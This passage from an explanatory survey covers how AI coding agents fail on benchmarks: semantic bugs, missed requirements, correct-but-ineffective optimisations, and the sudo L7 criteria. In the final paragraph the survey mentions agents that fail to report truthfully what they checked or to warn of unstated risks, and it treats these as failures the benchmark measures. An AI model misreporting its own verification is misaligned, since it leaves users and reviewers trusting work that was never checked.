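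The circle through a triangle's three corners is often the smallest circle that encloses them, but not when the triangle is obtuse. For the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 2.5, while the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 2. A program that uses the first circle to check whether the points fit inside a circle of radius 2.2 will return the wrong answer. Programs with this error compile and run, and comparing one with another agent's version may not reveal it.

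### Failures in the work, not the code

Many recent studies of agents record the step at which the work went wrong instead of sorting the faults in the code. *LoLBench* (2026), which covers 28 agents on large systems, attributes more failures to not finding the relevant code than to editing it badly. *Pairing Matters* (2026) sorts 1,100 failed runs of lightweight agents into five types of behaviour and finds that both the number of failures and the mix of types vary by model.

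These categories can't be mapped onto the four main ones, because the same failure can lead to different kinds of error. An agent that never opens the right file might write a call with the wrong parameters, code that crashes, or a program that leaves out half of what was requested.

Some of the step-based figures are also error rates, measured as percentages of all tasks, not shares of failures. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compares DeepSeek-V4-Pro in two agent programs, Codex and Claude Code. The model solved almost the same proportion of tasks in each, 40.5% and 39.3%, but the causes of its failures were distributed quite differently. Missed requirements caused failure in 26.4% of tasks with Codex and 40.5% with Claude Code, while faults in writing or checking the code caused it in 23.9% and 7.4%. As shares of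 the failures, missed requirements were about 44% and 67%.

Code can also do what its author intended and still miss the goal. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) asked agents to make software systems faster. In 48.7% of the 982 attempts that scored zero, the changes were correct and compiled but did not make the software faster. This is semantic deviation in the broad sense, although a reviewer might find nothing wrong with the code.

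*sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) holds the newest models to a still wider standard. The benchmark has 60 tasks by senior engineers, and its results are from November 2026. An attempt passes only if it meets every essential criterion, and 203 of the 374 essential criteria (54%) are about something other than whether the code works, such as whether the agent warned of an unstated risk or reported truthfully what it had checked. For example, the benchmark is meant to catch a password manager that has every requested feature but shows saved passwords in plain text. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 52.2% of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra 31.1%. The leaderboard gives one pass rate per model, so readers can't tell how many of the failed attempts contained faulty code.
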